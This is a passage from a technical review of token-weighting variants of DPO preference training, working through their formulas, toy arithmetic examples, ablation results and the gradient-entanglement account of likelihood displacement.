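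Reducing the oracle's training data was riskier. Yang and colleagues argue that an oracle trained on a random subset gives a "pessimistic" estimate of the reward, meaning too low on average. Their proof assumes that policies trained on random subsets average out to the policy trained on all the data, but representative subsets do not guarantee this. Whether the estimate is pessimistic is also irrelevant, since SePO uses only the ranking of tokens within a response. In practice, an oracle trained on less than 40 per cent of the data left TinyLLaMA worse than before preference training. The same happened below 50 per cent for LLaMA2-Chat-7B and below 70 per cent for the 13B model. These failures show that the choice of tokens matters under SePO's loss, since training on poorly chosen tokens can be worse than no preference training.

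SePO requires extra computation for the oracle's DPO run, any fine-tuning that its base model needs, and one pass over the data to score the tokens. In the conference version of the paper, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report up to 60 per cent fewer GPU training hours. Leaving tokens out of the loss cannot explain much of that, because the policy still has to process them as context for the tokens it keeps. Dropping the reference model would save about a quarter of the computation, if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass. The rest of the reduction would have to come from other differences, perhaps fewer training steps or a comparison with a method that needs more computation.

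*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) scores tokens without a separate oracle, using the gap between the current policy and a reference model. It reports that a stronger reference model improves the scores. The extra work therefore shifts from training an oracle to obtaining a better reference model.

### TGDPO: a token reward inside beta

TGDPO takes the token reward r̂_t from a model already trained with DPO and multiplies beta at each token by the weight w_t = f(r̂_t), where f is any positive function. TIS-DPO's exponential is one such function, although TIS-DPO also adds KL terms. To emphasise the worst tokens of the rejected response, f has to be larger for lower rewards on that side, as TIS-DPO's weight is.

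The derivation first splits the RLHF objective into a separate problem for each position, whose best values add up to an upper bound on the best value of the original. It then divides the token's true reward r by f(r̂) and solves

    maximise  E_{y ~ π}[ r(s, y) / ( beta × f(r̂(s, y)) ) − log( π(y | s) / π_ref(y | s) ) ]

Moving the weight from the KL penalty to the reward keeps the penalty uniform, so the weight can depend on the token itself. But the policy no longer maximises the original reward. If two candidates have rewards of 2 and 1 and f gives them 3 and 1, dividing by f changes the rewards to 0.67 and 1, so the worse token gets the higher reward. Slower-growing functions keep the order but still shrink the advantage of the tokens that the first model rates highly. The solution also contains a constant for each prefix, multiplied by the weight. *TGDPO* uses a new theoretical result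 to eliminate these constants from the comparison.

The method adds a first DPO run and a scoring pass, so training takes roughly twice as long if developers need the first model only for its rewards. *TGDPO* reports that the method is robust to variations in the token rewards. This is convenient but has two possible explanations. Different reward models may agree on which tokens matter, or the result may not depend much on which tokens get the large weights. Training with random weights from the same distribution would distinguish the two.

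### TLRS-DPO: the policy's own gap as a risk score

TLRS-DPO needs no second trained model. Its risk score for a rejected token is the current policy's log-ratio a_t, passed through a ReLU or its smooth version, softplus, so that the score is never negative. A token is "high-risk" if its score exceeds the response's median by a chosen multiple of the typical deviation from that median. The method adds the average score of these tokens to the ordinary DPO loss as a penalty, with a coefficient that grows during training. Because the penalty is outside the sigmoid, the gate does not reduce it when the policy already separates the pair.

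TLRS-DPO thus treats a rejected token as risky if the policy has made it more likely than the reference model does. TIS-DPO and SePO interpret a positive gap in the opposite way, as a sign that the token is good and that training should spare it. They measure the gap with a finished model and treat it as evidence about the token, whereas TLRS-DPO measures it with the current policy and treats it as a possible mistake.

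This helps when training on the chosen response has accidentally raised the probability of a bad token in the rejected one. It does harm when other pairs have correctly trained the policy to write "24" after "6 × 4 =", because TLRS-DPO then adds a penalty to a correct step. In the earlier table for this example, no rejected token had a positive log-ratio. A ReLU would give all eight tokens a score of zero, and softplus would give the wrong answer "18" the lowest score, because DPO had already reduced its probability the most. With a ReLU, the selection rule also selects every token if more than half of the scores are zero, because the median and the typical deviation are then both zero and every token meets the threshold.

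The scoring adds less than 5 per cent to GPU time. In an ablation on part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.4 per cent with DPO, 80.7 per cent with the full method and 75.1 per cent without token-level scoring. The scores therefore seem to improve accuracy, but *TLRS-DPO* includes no comparison with a penalty on randomly chosen tokens. It also reports lower average risk after training, which is weak evidence of better behaviour because the loss directly penalises that risk.

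### Using DPO's token rewards to repair DPO

SePO, TGDPO and the best version of TIS-DPO are all partly circular. DPO does not identify which tokens are important, yet these methods use a first DPO run to find them. That run uses the same kind of whole-response labels as the second, and those labels do not determine a unique reward for each token.

Errors from the first run can therefore carry over. If the policy from the earlier arithmetic example served as SePO's oracle, keeping 30 per cent of the tokens, rounded down, would leave one of the five chosen tokens and two of the eight rejected ones. On the chosen side, SePO would keep the opening "24" and drop the correct answer "19", because "24" had the larger log-ratio. On the rejected side, it would keep "18" but also the harmless opening "6". DPO moves uncertain tokens more than confident ones, so SePO's selection favours uncertain tokens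 too. A second run with swapped labels would not remove this bias, because an uncertain token moves easily in both directions, which widens its gap.

This circular procedure can still add information, because the model has seen the whole dataset by the end of the first run. Its score for a token in one pair therefore also reflects what it learnt from thousands of other pairs. The second run can use these scores from the start, for example to avoid penalising a correct step in a rejected response. SparsePO's mask can do this only later in training.

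TIS-DPO's results suggest that this pooling helps. Its policy gave far more safe answers than one trained with standard DPO, the method Liu and colleagues also use to train the model π+. When they swapped the labels of 20 per cent of the pairs, the share of safe answers fell by 9.2 percentage points under DPO and by 3.5 points under TIS-DPO with DPO-trained models.

But the weights may have achieved this without good credit assignment within responses. Suppose a refusal has ended up on the rejected side by mistake. The opposed models still score its words as safe, so the words have positive gaps and their weights can fall to 0.22. The harmful answer on the chosen side has negative gaps, with weights as low as 0.61. TIS-DPO does not hold the average weight of a response constant, so the whole mislabelled pair counts less. A single weight for each response could have much of the same effect.

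Shuffling the estimated weights among the tokens of each response would separate the two explanations, because it keeps the response's total weight the same but assigns the weights to tokens at random. Liu and colleagues did not run this control, and the 2024 version of SePO has no comparison with a random 30 per cent of the tokens.

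## Weights taken from the model's own signals

Training a separate model to find the important tokens requires at least one extra run, usually on the same labels. Four methods instead use quantities taken directly from the policy or the reference model. ConfPO uses the probability that the policy gives each token, and AttentionPO uses the reference model's attention while it compares the two responses. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced TI-DPO, which measures how sensitive one of the model's predictions is to each token. Se-DPO combines the size of a token's implicit reward with the reference model's uncertainty.

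| Method | Signal | Timing | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | Token probability | Every training step | None |
| AttentionPO | Attention from a verdict on the pair | Once, before training | Two forward passes per pair |
| TI-DPO | Sensitivity to the token's embedding, mixed with its position | Every training step | Extra gradients and a generated response |
| Se-DPO | Size of the implicit reward and entropy | Every step after a warm-up | About 7 per cent more training time |

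None of these four signals distinguishes tokens that helped the response from tokens that harmed it. They can be large for an influential token of either kind, and whether training pushes the token's probability up or down depends only on which response contains it. A mistake in a chosen response can therefore get a strong push upwards, whereas TIS-DPO gives such a token a small weight.

### Confidence

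ConfPO trains only on tokens whose probability is at or below the average for their response. It minimises

    −log sigmoid( beta × [ mean log π over kept chosen tokens − mean log π over kept rejected tokens ] − gamma )

The average is the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities under the current policy, so the selection changes during training. The constant gamma is a target margin, so the gate is 0.5 when the chosen response leads by gamma. Apart from the token selection, the loss is the same as SimPO's, so it has no reference model.

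In the earlier arithmetic example, the average token probability in the rejected response "6 × 4 = 24, so 18" is 0.65. ConfPO keeps "6", the comma, "so" and the wrong answer "18", and drops the other four tokens, including the correct product "24". Dropping them raises the share of the push on "18" only from 32 to 35 per cent, because under DPO those four tokens received just 0.38 out of a total push of 5.58. ConfPO has a larger effect by averaging over four tokens instead of eight, which doubles the coefficient of each remaining token, and by removing the dropped tokens' influence on the gate.

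In the chosen response "24 − 5 = 19", the average token probability is 0.77, which equals the probability of "19", so ConfPO only just selects the correct answer. If the probability of "19" rises while the others stay the same, ConfPO drops it. In a rejected response, a selected token stays selected as its probability falls, and without a reference model only the gate limits the fall.

The rationale for the method is that unlikely tokens tend to have larger parameter gradients. *ConfPO* reports that most tokens in sampled responses have small gradients and a few have very large ones. Measuring each token's gradient would take a separate backward pass, whereas its probability is already available. But a large gradient may have nothing to do with the preference label, so experiments are needed to test whether unlikely tokens matter for the preference.

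One experiment used SimPO to train one model on only the tokens with above-average probability and another on only those with below-average probability. Both learnt to separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones in their training data. But the model trained on high-probability tokens won as many AlpacaEval comparisons as before training, or fewer, while the model trained on low-probability tokens did better than one trained on all tokens. High-probability tokens apparently differ enough between chosen and rejected responses for a model to fit the labels, but learning those differences does not improve its answers.

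*ConfPO* also includes the control missing from several other methods, a random selection of the same share of tokens. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Tokens in the loss | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Random selection | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| At or below average probability (ConfPO) | 28.9% | 28.3% |

ConfPO's lead over SimPO is about as large as the standard deviation of 1.6 points that the paper gives for its win rates. Its lead over random selection is several times as large, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because unlikely tokens supply most of the gradient, so random selection removes far more of it than ConfPO does. Other thresholds, a fixed probability of 0.6 and the geometric mean, gave results between 27.2 and 28.2 per cent, so the exact cut-off seems to matter little.

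The same selection also raised the win rates with DPO's loss, from 18.1 to 23.3 per cent and from 25.4 to 29.4 per cent. These gains are larger, but the DPO models in the comparison were public models from another research group, and an unscaled mask also changes the effective beta.

ConfPO selects about 40 per cent of the tokens at the start of training and 45 to 49 per cent at the end, spread almost evenly across the response. *ConfPO* argues that leaving out the rest reduces over-optimisation, in which further training improves the score in the loss but makes the answers worse. As evidence, it plots answer quality against the squared KL divergence from the starting model, with one point for each hyperparameter setting. Quality first rises with divergence and then falls, and ConfPO's points lie above SimPO's for both models. The paper attributes this to avoiding unnecessary divergence on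 unimportant tokens.

On Llama-3 8B, ConfPO's answers were about 50 per cent longer than SimPO's, and correcting for length cut its lead in win rate from 7.0 points to 1.3. According to the paper, the effect on over-optimisation needs further study.

Confidence is a poor guide to which tokens matter when the policy is confidently wrong. Suppose the rejected response repeats a common misconception, and the policy gives the key token a probability of 0.95. DPO would push this token's probability down weakly, but ConfPO leaves the token out, even though it may be why the response was rejected. ConfPO also keeps training on harmless words such as "so" just because the policy gave them a low probability.

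### Attention

To update a token's representation, an attention head in a language model takes a weighted average over that token and the earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. Huang and colleagues reason that when a model judges two responses, the tokens that get the most attention are probably the ones that matter.

AttentionPO shows the reference model the prompt and both responses, without the label, and asks for a one-token verdict, "A" or "B". It then reads the attention from the verdict token to every response token in the last layer and averages it over the heads. A second round presents the responses in the opposite order, because language-model judges can favour a response for its place in the prompt. If A_t is the average attention over both rounds and n is the length of the response, the weight is

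    w_t = n × A_t / Σ_s A_s

The first token's weight needs correcting because language models tend to attend heavily to initial tokens regardless of their meaning, a phenomenon known as an attention sink. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first token of a response received 8.25 per cent of the response's attention on average, and in a less thoroughly trained version of the model it received 12.55 per cent. In a 200-token response, 8.25 per cent is a weight of 16.5. Huang and colleagues set the first token's weight to 1 and scale up the others, in this case by about 8 per cent, to keep the average at 1.

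This correction does not change the weights of the second and third tokens. The second token had 2.11 per cent of the attention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is a weight of about 7.5 in a response of average length, although Huang and colleagues describe the opening words as mostly unimportant. The correction seems to matter little. Without it, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 60.8 to 61.1 per cent, and the falls on other benchmarks were mostly small, although Huang and colleagues report that leaving it out hurt performance on all benchmarks.

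They also compared attention with other sources of weights for the same model:

| Source of weights | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (DPO) | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| Attention in the last layer | 60.8% | 52.1% |
| Attention combined across all layers | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own written scores | 58.0% | 61.4% |

To produce the written scores, the reference model divided each response into parts and rated their importance from 1 to 5, because it could not reliably score every token. Even then it often failed to reproduce the text, and only 10,111 of about 60,000 training pairs were usable. Huang and colleagues compensated for the smaller dataset by training for five epochs instead of one. These coarse scores did almost as well as attention on AlpacaEval and much better on Arena-Hard, so the gains do not seem to require precise weights for single tokens.

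Two findings cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's judgement. Of the five layers tested, the first and last worked better than the middle ones. But in the first layer, the verdict token has not yet received any information from the responses, so its attention can depend only on their tokens and the positions of those tokens, much like a fixed list of word weights, and not on how the responses compare. Combining attention across layers also gave worse results than using the last layer alone, although earlier research that Huang and colleagues cite found that combined attention matches the true importance of tokens better.

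Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's output, since some have changed the attention without changing the prediction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not assume attention is interpretable. Shuffling the weights within each response, as suggested for TIS-DPO, would also be a useful control here.

Attention weights are most clearly misleading when the reference model misjudges the responses. Suppose it ranks "6 × 4 = 24, so 18" higher because the response shows the multiplication. Its attention may then fall on the correct working. The label still marks the response as rejected, and AttentionPO doesn't check the model's judgement against the label, so it would push that working down harder than DPO does.

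### Input gradients and position

TI-DPO measures how much a small change to a token would change one of the model's predictions. A language model represents each input token by an embedding, a list of numbers e_t. TI-DPO takes the largest logit at the final position, L_max, and computes its gradient with respect to every embedding. The raw importance of a token is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient:

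    I_t = || ∂ L_max / ∂ e_t ||_1

The final position predicts what comes next, so in a complete response this weight will often measure how much a token influences the prediction that the response ends. The calculation uses neither the preference label nor the other response. A long list might strongly influence where the response ends without having anything to do with why people preferred that response.

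Yang and colleagues mix these scores with a bell-shaped prior over positions. For a response of T tokens, counted from 0, the weight is

    w_t = lambda × I_t / Σ_s I_s + (1 − lambda) × G_t

    G_t ∝ exp( −(t − (T − 1)/2)² / (2 × (T/4)²) )

The prior keeps noisy gradients from dominating the weights. It also counteracts language models' tendency to make less use of the middle of a text than of its beginning and end. Scaled to an average of 1, it gives tokens in the middle of a long response a weight of about 1.7 and those at either end about 0.2. Performance was stable for lambda from 0.3 to 0.7.

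The evidence that models neglect the middle comes from testing how they use information in long inputs. TI-DPO assumes that the same bias affects gradients within a response, and that the middle of the response contains what Yang and colleagues call the semantic core. The second assumption is wrong for many responses, since a refusal usually comes at the start and the answer to a calculation comes at the end. In "6 × 4 = 24, so 18", the prior alone gives the correct product "24" about 20 per cent of the total weight and the wrong answer "18" only 4.5 per cent.

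TI-DPO also adds a second term to the loss. During training, the policy writes a response of its own, called the anchor. With d_t for the anchor's token log-ratios, b_t for the chosen response's and c_t for the rejected one's, the added term is proportional to

    max( 0, Σ_t (d_t − b_t)² − Σ_t (d_t − c_t)² + constant )

This triplet loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one by at least the constant. "Closer" here refers to log-ratios, not wording or meaning. The formula compares, for example, the fifth token of one text with the fifth token of another, even if the two have nothing in common, and two very different tokens can have the same log-ratio.

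The theory offered for TI-DPO does not help identify important tokens either. A lemma states that if unimportant tokens contribute only independent noise, giving them weights below 1 reduces the noise. This is true, but a weight of 0.5 on every token would also cut the noise variance to a quarter, while halving the useful signal. A theorem on the reward of the resulting policy assumes that the weights are already close to zero on unimportant tokens.

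The ablation is more informative. Yang and colleagues tested variants of the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in six categories, including mathematics, code and reliability. The average scores are:

| Variant | Average of six categories |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 |
| Full TI-DPO | 60.7 |
| Without the prior | 58.5 |
| Without the triplet loss | 58.3 |
| Equal weights | 56.6 |
| Random weights | 55.2 |

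On these figures, the weights contribute more than the triplet loss, and the prior helps despite its doubtful assumptions. The full method's gains over the starting model are whole numbers in all six categories (2, 3, 8, 5, 12 and 10 points), although the scores have one decimal place. Measured scores would rarely produce this pattern, so it is better not to rely on small differences in the table.

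The published weights also do not fit the formula. In one example response of 16 words, "promptly" has a weight of 1.00 and three other words have weights above 0.8, although the weights should add up to about 1. The word "that", in the middle of the response, has a weight of only 0.02, but the prior should have made it much higher. The example may show rescaled gradient scores without the prior. When Huang and colleagues ran TI-DPO themselves, both models ended up close to their starting scores, so the method may depend on details that the formulas don't specify.

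Yang and colleagues also checked whether higher weights go with correct answers. For 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, they correlated the average of the five largest weights with whether the answer was right. The coefficients were between 0.18 and 0.35, and even the highest accounts for only 12 per cent of the variation. The test also provides little evidence about credit assignment, because it uses the size of the largest weights but not which tokens have them.

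### Implicit reward and uncertainty

Se-DPO treats the implicit reward of each token, beta × a_t, as a noisy estimate r̂_t, equal to the token's true reward r_t plus random noise with variance v_t. If the noise is independent between tokens, the weighted sum Σ w_t r̂_t has variance Σ w_t² v_t. Se-DPO chooses the weights that minimise this variance while keeping the total signal, Σ w_t |r_t|, fixed. Without this constraint, the variance could be reduced simply by shrinking every weight.

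A little more weight on token t adds |r_t| to the signal and 2 w_t v_t to the variance, per unit of weight. At the best solution, the ratio of these two quantities has to be the same for every token. Otherwise one could shift weight from a token where signal costs a lot of variance to one where it costs less. So 2 w_t v_t is proportional to |r_t|, and

    w_t ∝ |r_t| / v_t

For example, the wrong answer "18" might have a true reward of size 2 and a noise variance of 1, while the harmless "so" has a size of 1 and a variance of 4. The formula gives weights of 2/1 = 2 and 1/4 = 0.25, or 1.78 and 0.22 after scaling to an average of 1. The signal is then 3.78 and the variance 3.36. Equal weights of 1.26 would give the same signal with a variance of 7.93, so the best weights remove more than half of the noise variance.

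The result depends on an unusual definition of the signal as the sum of the absolute values of the token rewards. The formula preserves this sum, but the label depends on the signed sum. If a chosen response has two tokens, with rewards of 2 and −1, its total reward is 1 but its signal is 3. The formula weights each token in proportion to the absolute value of its reward, so training raises the probability of both, including the one with the negative reward.

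In practice, nobody knows the true rewards or the variances. Se-DPO replaces |r_t| with the size of the current implicit reward, and v_t with the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution:

    H_t = −Σ_v π_ref(v) × log π_ref(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the reference model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more alternatives.

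Dividing by entropy can help, as the chosen response in the arithmetic example shows. The opening "24" has a log-ratio of 0.18 and the correct answer "19" has 0.10, so weighting by the size of the reward alone favours the opening. But the model could have opened its answer in many ways, so entropy is likely to be higher there. If it is 1.8 at the opening and 0.9 at the answer, dividing the log-ratios by entropy gives 0.100 and 0.111, and "19" gets more weight. This partly reverses DPO's tendency to change the probabilities of uncertain tokens most.

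To justify the substitution, *Se-DPO* tracked implicit rewards in a run of ordinary DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It estimated each token's variance from the changes in its reward over the second half of training and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with entropy. However, a token's reward can change because the policy is learning, not only because of noise. Tokens at uncertain positions tend to receive larger updates, so their rewards would vary more even if they were no noisier.

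ConfPO and Se-DPO both observe that uncertain tokens respond strongly to training, but ConfPO treats the response as a sign of useful information and Se-DPO treats it as a source of noise. Both methods favour a surprising token at a position where the model was confident, because the token has a low probability and the position has low entropy. Where ten continuations are about equally likely, ConfPO would normally keep any of them, while Se-DPO's formula gives them little weight. The low weight is sensible if the continuations are synonyms, but harmful if the reference model gives "18" and "19" similar probabilities, because the preference depends on that choice.

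### The calibration network, normalisation and warm-up

Se-DPO trains a small network to compute each token's weight from its reward and entropy. Using the ratio of reward to entropy directly would produce extreme weights when the entropy is close to zero. A reward of 0.01 at an entropy of 0.001 would count twenty times as much as a reward of 1 at an entropy of 2. The correlation between entropy and variance also weakens for tokens with large rewards. The network has one hidden layer of 16 units, 65 parameters in all, and a final softplus function that keeps the weights positive.

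The preference loss trains this network together with the policy, as it does with SparsePO's mask, but the network is less able to exploit the loss. Its only input is the size of a token's log-ratio, without the sign or the response the token belongs to. It can therefore shift weight between kinds of tokens but cannot single out a token whose log-ratio disagrees with the label. Scaling the weights to an average of 1 in each response also prevents the network from shrinking or enlarging all of them together.

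At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the rewards give no basis for weighting tokens differently. Se-DPO therefore uses equal weights for the first 4 per cent of the steps. The length of this warm-up matters because weights proportional to the size of the reward preserve the pattern it produces. Suppose two tokens in a response have log-ratios of 0.4 and 0.1 when the warm-up ends. If each can vary freely and moves in proportion to its weight, the ratio stays at four to one, and the log-ratios are 1.2 and 0.3 when their sum reaches 1.5. With equal weights they would be 0.9 and 0.6.

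The best length for the warm-up is unclear from these measurements. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 22.1 per cent without a warm-up, 28.8 with 4 per cent, 22.8 with 20 per cent and 25.2 with 50 per cent. Some of the advantage of the 4 per cent setting may be due to chance, because the win rate does not rise or fall steadily with warm-up length and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was slightly higher with no warm-up.

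In other ablations on the same model, either signal alone improved on DPO, but the fixed ratio of reward to entropy was not consistently better than a single signal. The results therefore support the general idea of using both quantities more than they support the formula, and the learned combination does better than the one based on the theory.

### Drift during training

*Se-DPO* claims that weights computed once go out of date because the important tokens change during training. In a separate run with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, only 33.6 per cent of the tokens in the top fifth by learned weight at an early checkpoint were still in the top fifth at the end, where 20 per cent would be expected by chance. The correlation between the early and final weights was 0.493.

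Some of this drift occurs because the network that produces the weights is also learning during the run, so the weights would change even if its inputs stayed the same. The size of the implicit reward does not depend on this network and was more stable. In the ordinary DPO run, the top tokens by this measure early and late in training overlapped by 56 per cent. The annotators' reasons for preferring a response stay the same during training, so the rest of the drift reflects changes in the model's estimate of those reasons or in the number of tokens from which it still has something to learn.

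If the only problem with early estimates is noise, weights from a finished model should be better than early ones, and holding them constant does no harm. *Se-DPO* supports this reading by attributing the odd token rewards that other researchers have found to the early state of training. But if training should concentrate on whatever the policy has not yet learnt, even perfect estimates of what the annotators cared about would become less useful over time, and the weights would have to change with the policy.

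The paper's main test compares Se-DPO with a version that computes the weights at the end of the warm-up and then freezes them. Across four combinations of models and training data, the frozen weights raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points over DPO. Se-DPO added another 3.2 to 9.4 points. Updating the weights is clearly better than freezing them after 4 per cent of training, but at that stage the implicit rewards are still small and unreliable.

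TIS-DPO, SePO and TGDPO avoid this problem by taking their weights from models that have already finished training. In the same experiments, TGDPO beat the frozen early weights in all four cases, by 1.3 to 5.7 points, and beat Se-DPO in one of the four. TGDPO also differs from both in other ways, so the comparison is not decisive. A direct test would take Se-DPO's weights from the end of one run, keep them fixed in a second run, and compare the result with that of weights that continue to change.

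The drift is an even weaker objection to AttentionPO, which computes its weights before training from the content of the two responses. Those weights do not estimate the policy's progress, so they cannot become outdated in the same sense. They could still become less useful once the policy has learnt the tokens they emphasise, but the gate already reduces the update for pairs that the policy separates well.

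## Tokens that the chosen and rejected responses share

Two responses to the same prompt usually share many words. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and these effects cancel exactly on a shared opening. They don't cancel on a shared word that appears after the responses diverge, where lowering the word's probability in the rejected response can also lower it in the chosen one.

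### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss falls whenever the margin grows, even if both responses become less likely. For example, if the chosen response loses 5 nats of log-probability and the rejected one loses 20, the margin rises by 1.5 at a beta of 0.1. This fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses that the label gives no information about.

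Pal and colleagues (2024) observed this fall in probability in datasets whose paired responses differ by only a few edits, and proposed DPOP, which penalises it directly. Razin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) related displacement to the similarity of the two responses' hidden states and, according to Saini and colleagues, used that similarity to filter the training data. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also covers the opposite case, in which both probabilities rise.

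How much harm this does depends on where the responses come from. Yuan and colleagues say that the policy should learn to produce chosen responses written by people or by a stronger model, and that the probability of unsafe rejected responses should fall. The ideal behaviour is less clear when both responses come from a model still in training, because the better of two mediocre answers need not become more likely.

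### When both probabilities move together

Let G_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters, and G_r the same gradient for the rejected response. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters by C × (G_c − G_r), where C is the learning rate times beta times the gate. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

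    change in log π(chosen)   ≈ C × ( |G_c|² − G_c · G_r )
    change in log π(rejected) ≈ C × ( G_c · G_r − |G_r|² )

The term G_c · G_r appears in both lines, so neither probability changes independently of the other response. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C × |G_c − G_r|², which is never negative, so the step always improves the margin. The individual probabilities can move in three ways:

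| Size of G_c · G_r | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Above \|G_c\|² but below \|G_r\|² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above \|G_r\|² but below \|G_c\|² | Rises further | Rises |

If the squared norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of C. If the inner product is 3 instead, the changes are +1 and −6.

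The chosen response loses probability only if the cosine between the two gradients exceeds |G_c| / |G_r|, which is 0.67 in this example. If the two norms are equal, the ratio is 1, which no cosine can exceed. Entanglement therefore does harm when the gradients point in similar directions and one is clearly larger. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger. DPO probably contributes to this, because its push weakens on chosen tokens during training but grows on rejected ones. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on Reddit summaries, DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses.

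Multiplying the rejected gradient by a constant c below 1 makes the condition for the chosen response easier to satisfy and the condition for the rejected response harder. The chosen response now rises if G_c · G_r is below |G_c|² / c, and the rejected one falls only if G_c · G_r is below c × |G_r|². In the first example, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls for any c between 0.56 and 0.80. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own norm, which amounts to setting c to |G_c| / |G_r|, or 0.67 here. This satisfies both conditions for any pair of gradients, at least for small steps.

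### Identical words and contrasting words

The inner product G_c · G_r is a sum over all pairs of a chosen token and a rejected token, and its terms can have opposite signs. Yuan and colleagues work out the case of two one-token responses in a model where only the last layer is trained. If the model gives M tokens equal probabilities, the cosine between the two gradients is −1/(M − 1). It is negative because, under the softmax, raising one token's logit lowers the other's probability.

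In one experiment on the effect of shared words, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The chosen and rejected responses differed only in the label, which was always wrong in the rejected response. With the bare answers "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen response became more likely, and the gradients of the two responses soon pointed in opposing directions. With "Positive sentiment." and "Negative sentiment.", the chosen response became less likely. Its probability fell further when the answers continued "based on my judgement". The cosine between the gradients rose with the number of shared words after the label.

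Yuan and colleagues compared the gradients token by token for one pair of responses that opened with shared words ("It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement"). The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product. The gradients of identical words had much higher cosine similarities, some close to 1.

The log-probability of the shared ending falls because of the softmax. Suppose the policy gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", and that any update to the logits in one context applies equally in the other. The chosen response pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by 0.1, but the rejected response pushes it down by 0.2, because the word has a lower probability there, so the logit falls overall. If all the remaining probability belongs to one other token, the log-probability of "sentiment" in the chosen response changes by −0.02,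 in units of C.

"Positive" itself gains much more at first. If it and "Negative" both start at a probability of 0.5, its log-probability rises by 1 in the same units. Once the policy gives "Positive" 0.99 and "Negative" 0.01, the gain is only 0.02, and a single shared word cancels it. Yuan and colleagues print the formula for this gain with the two probabilities swapped, which would make it grow during training. Long shared endings therefore do the most damage after the policy has learnt the contrast, although by then a closing gate may have slowed every update.

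The experiment does not fully confirm the theory. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their condition held for both kinds of ending, so the chosen response should have become more likely, but it became less likely. They suggest the small-step approximation is too loose. The condition also covers only the update from a single pair, whereas real training combines many pairs in each step and usually rescales the result with AdamW.

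A high cosine is also a poor guide to which shared words do damage. The words "It has a" before the label have identical gradients in both responses, so they cancel in G_c − G_r. They raise the inner product, but also both squared norms. The damage comes from words whose gradients are similar in direction but different in size, such as those in the ending.

Yuan and colleagues outline a loss that would contrast only the significant tokens. Each token has a learnable score, and a mask keeps the tokens whose scores reach a threshold. A penalty on the number of kept tokens makes the mask sparse, and a steep sigmoid replaces the threshold to make the scores trainable. They present it as a potential design, similar to SparsePO. It would share SparsePO's weakness of hiding chosen tokens that have lost probability. A mask that treats both copies of a shared opening alike would have no effect on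 that opening's contribution to the contrast.

### OTPO: more weight on what the responses share

In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view, and their method, OTPO, gives more weight to content found in both responses. They argue that this content is probably what the user asked for, by analogy with a majority vote over several answers, and that side remarks are more likely to differ.

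Optimal transport is the problem of moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the places are the tokens of the two responses, and the cost M_ij is the distance between the last-layer hidden states of chosen token i and rejected token j. OTPO looks for the amounts Γ_ij that minimise

    Σ Γ_ij M_ij + ε1 × Σ Γ_ij log Γ_ij + ε2 × [ KL(row totals, 1) + KL(column totals, 1) ]

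The first term favours matches between similar tokens, the second spreads each token over several matches, and the third pulls every token's total towards 1, its weight in DPO. At the minimum, each amount is proportional to

    exp( −M_ij / ε1 ) × ( row total i × column total j )^( −ε2 / ε1 )

The totals depend on the amounts in turn, so an algorithm updates them alternately until they stop changing.

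For a small case, take "24 19" as the chosen response and "24 so 18" as the rejected one. Let the two copies of "24" be 1 apart, "19" and "18" 2 apart, "so" 4 from everything, and the remaining combinations 3 apart. With ε1 at 1 and ε2 at 0.2, which Li and colleagues use for two of their three datasets, the solution is:

| Chosen token | Rejected "24" | Rejected "so" | Rejected "18" | Total | Weight |
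|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 1.27 |
| 19 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Total | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.90 | |
| Weight | 1.19 | 0.16 | 0.64 | | |

OTPO gets the weights by rescaling the totals so that each side adds up to the length of the shorter response, here 2. The harmless "so" has no close match and gets a weight of only 0.16, which is an improvement on DPO. But in the rejected response, the correct step "24" has almost twice the weight of the wrong answer "18", so training pushes its probability down harder than that of the wrong answer.

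The argument from majority voting identifies what is relevant to the question, but not what made one response better, since a statement that both responses make equally well cannot explain the preference. OTPO's weighting is better justified where the matched tokens play the same role but differ, like "19" and "18", because it then compares the two answers and gives little weight to the remarks around them. However, identical tokens tend to be even closer to each other. In a shared opening their distance is zero, so they receive large weights. Their contributions mostly cancel between the responses, and because the total weight is fixed, less remains for the tokens that differ.

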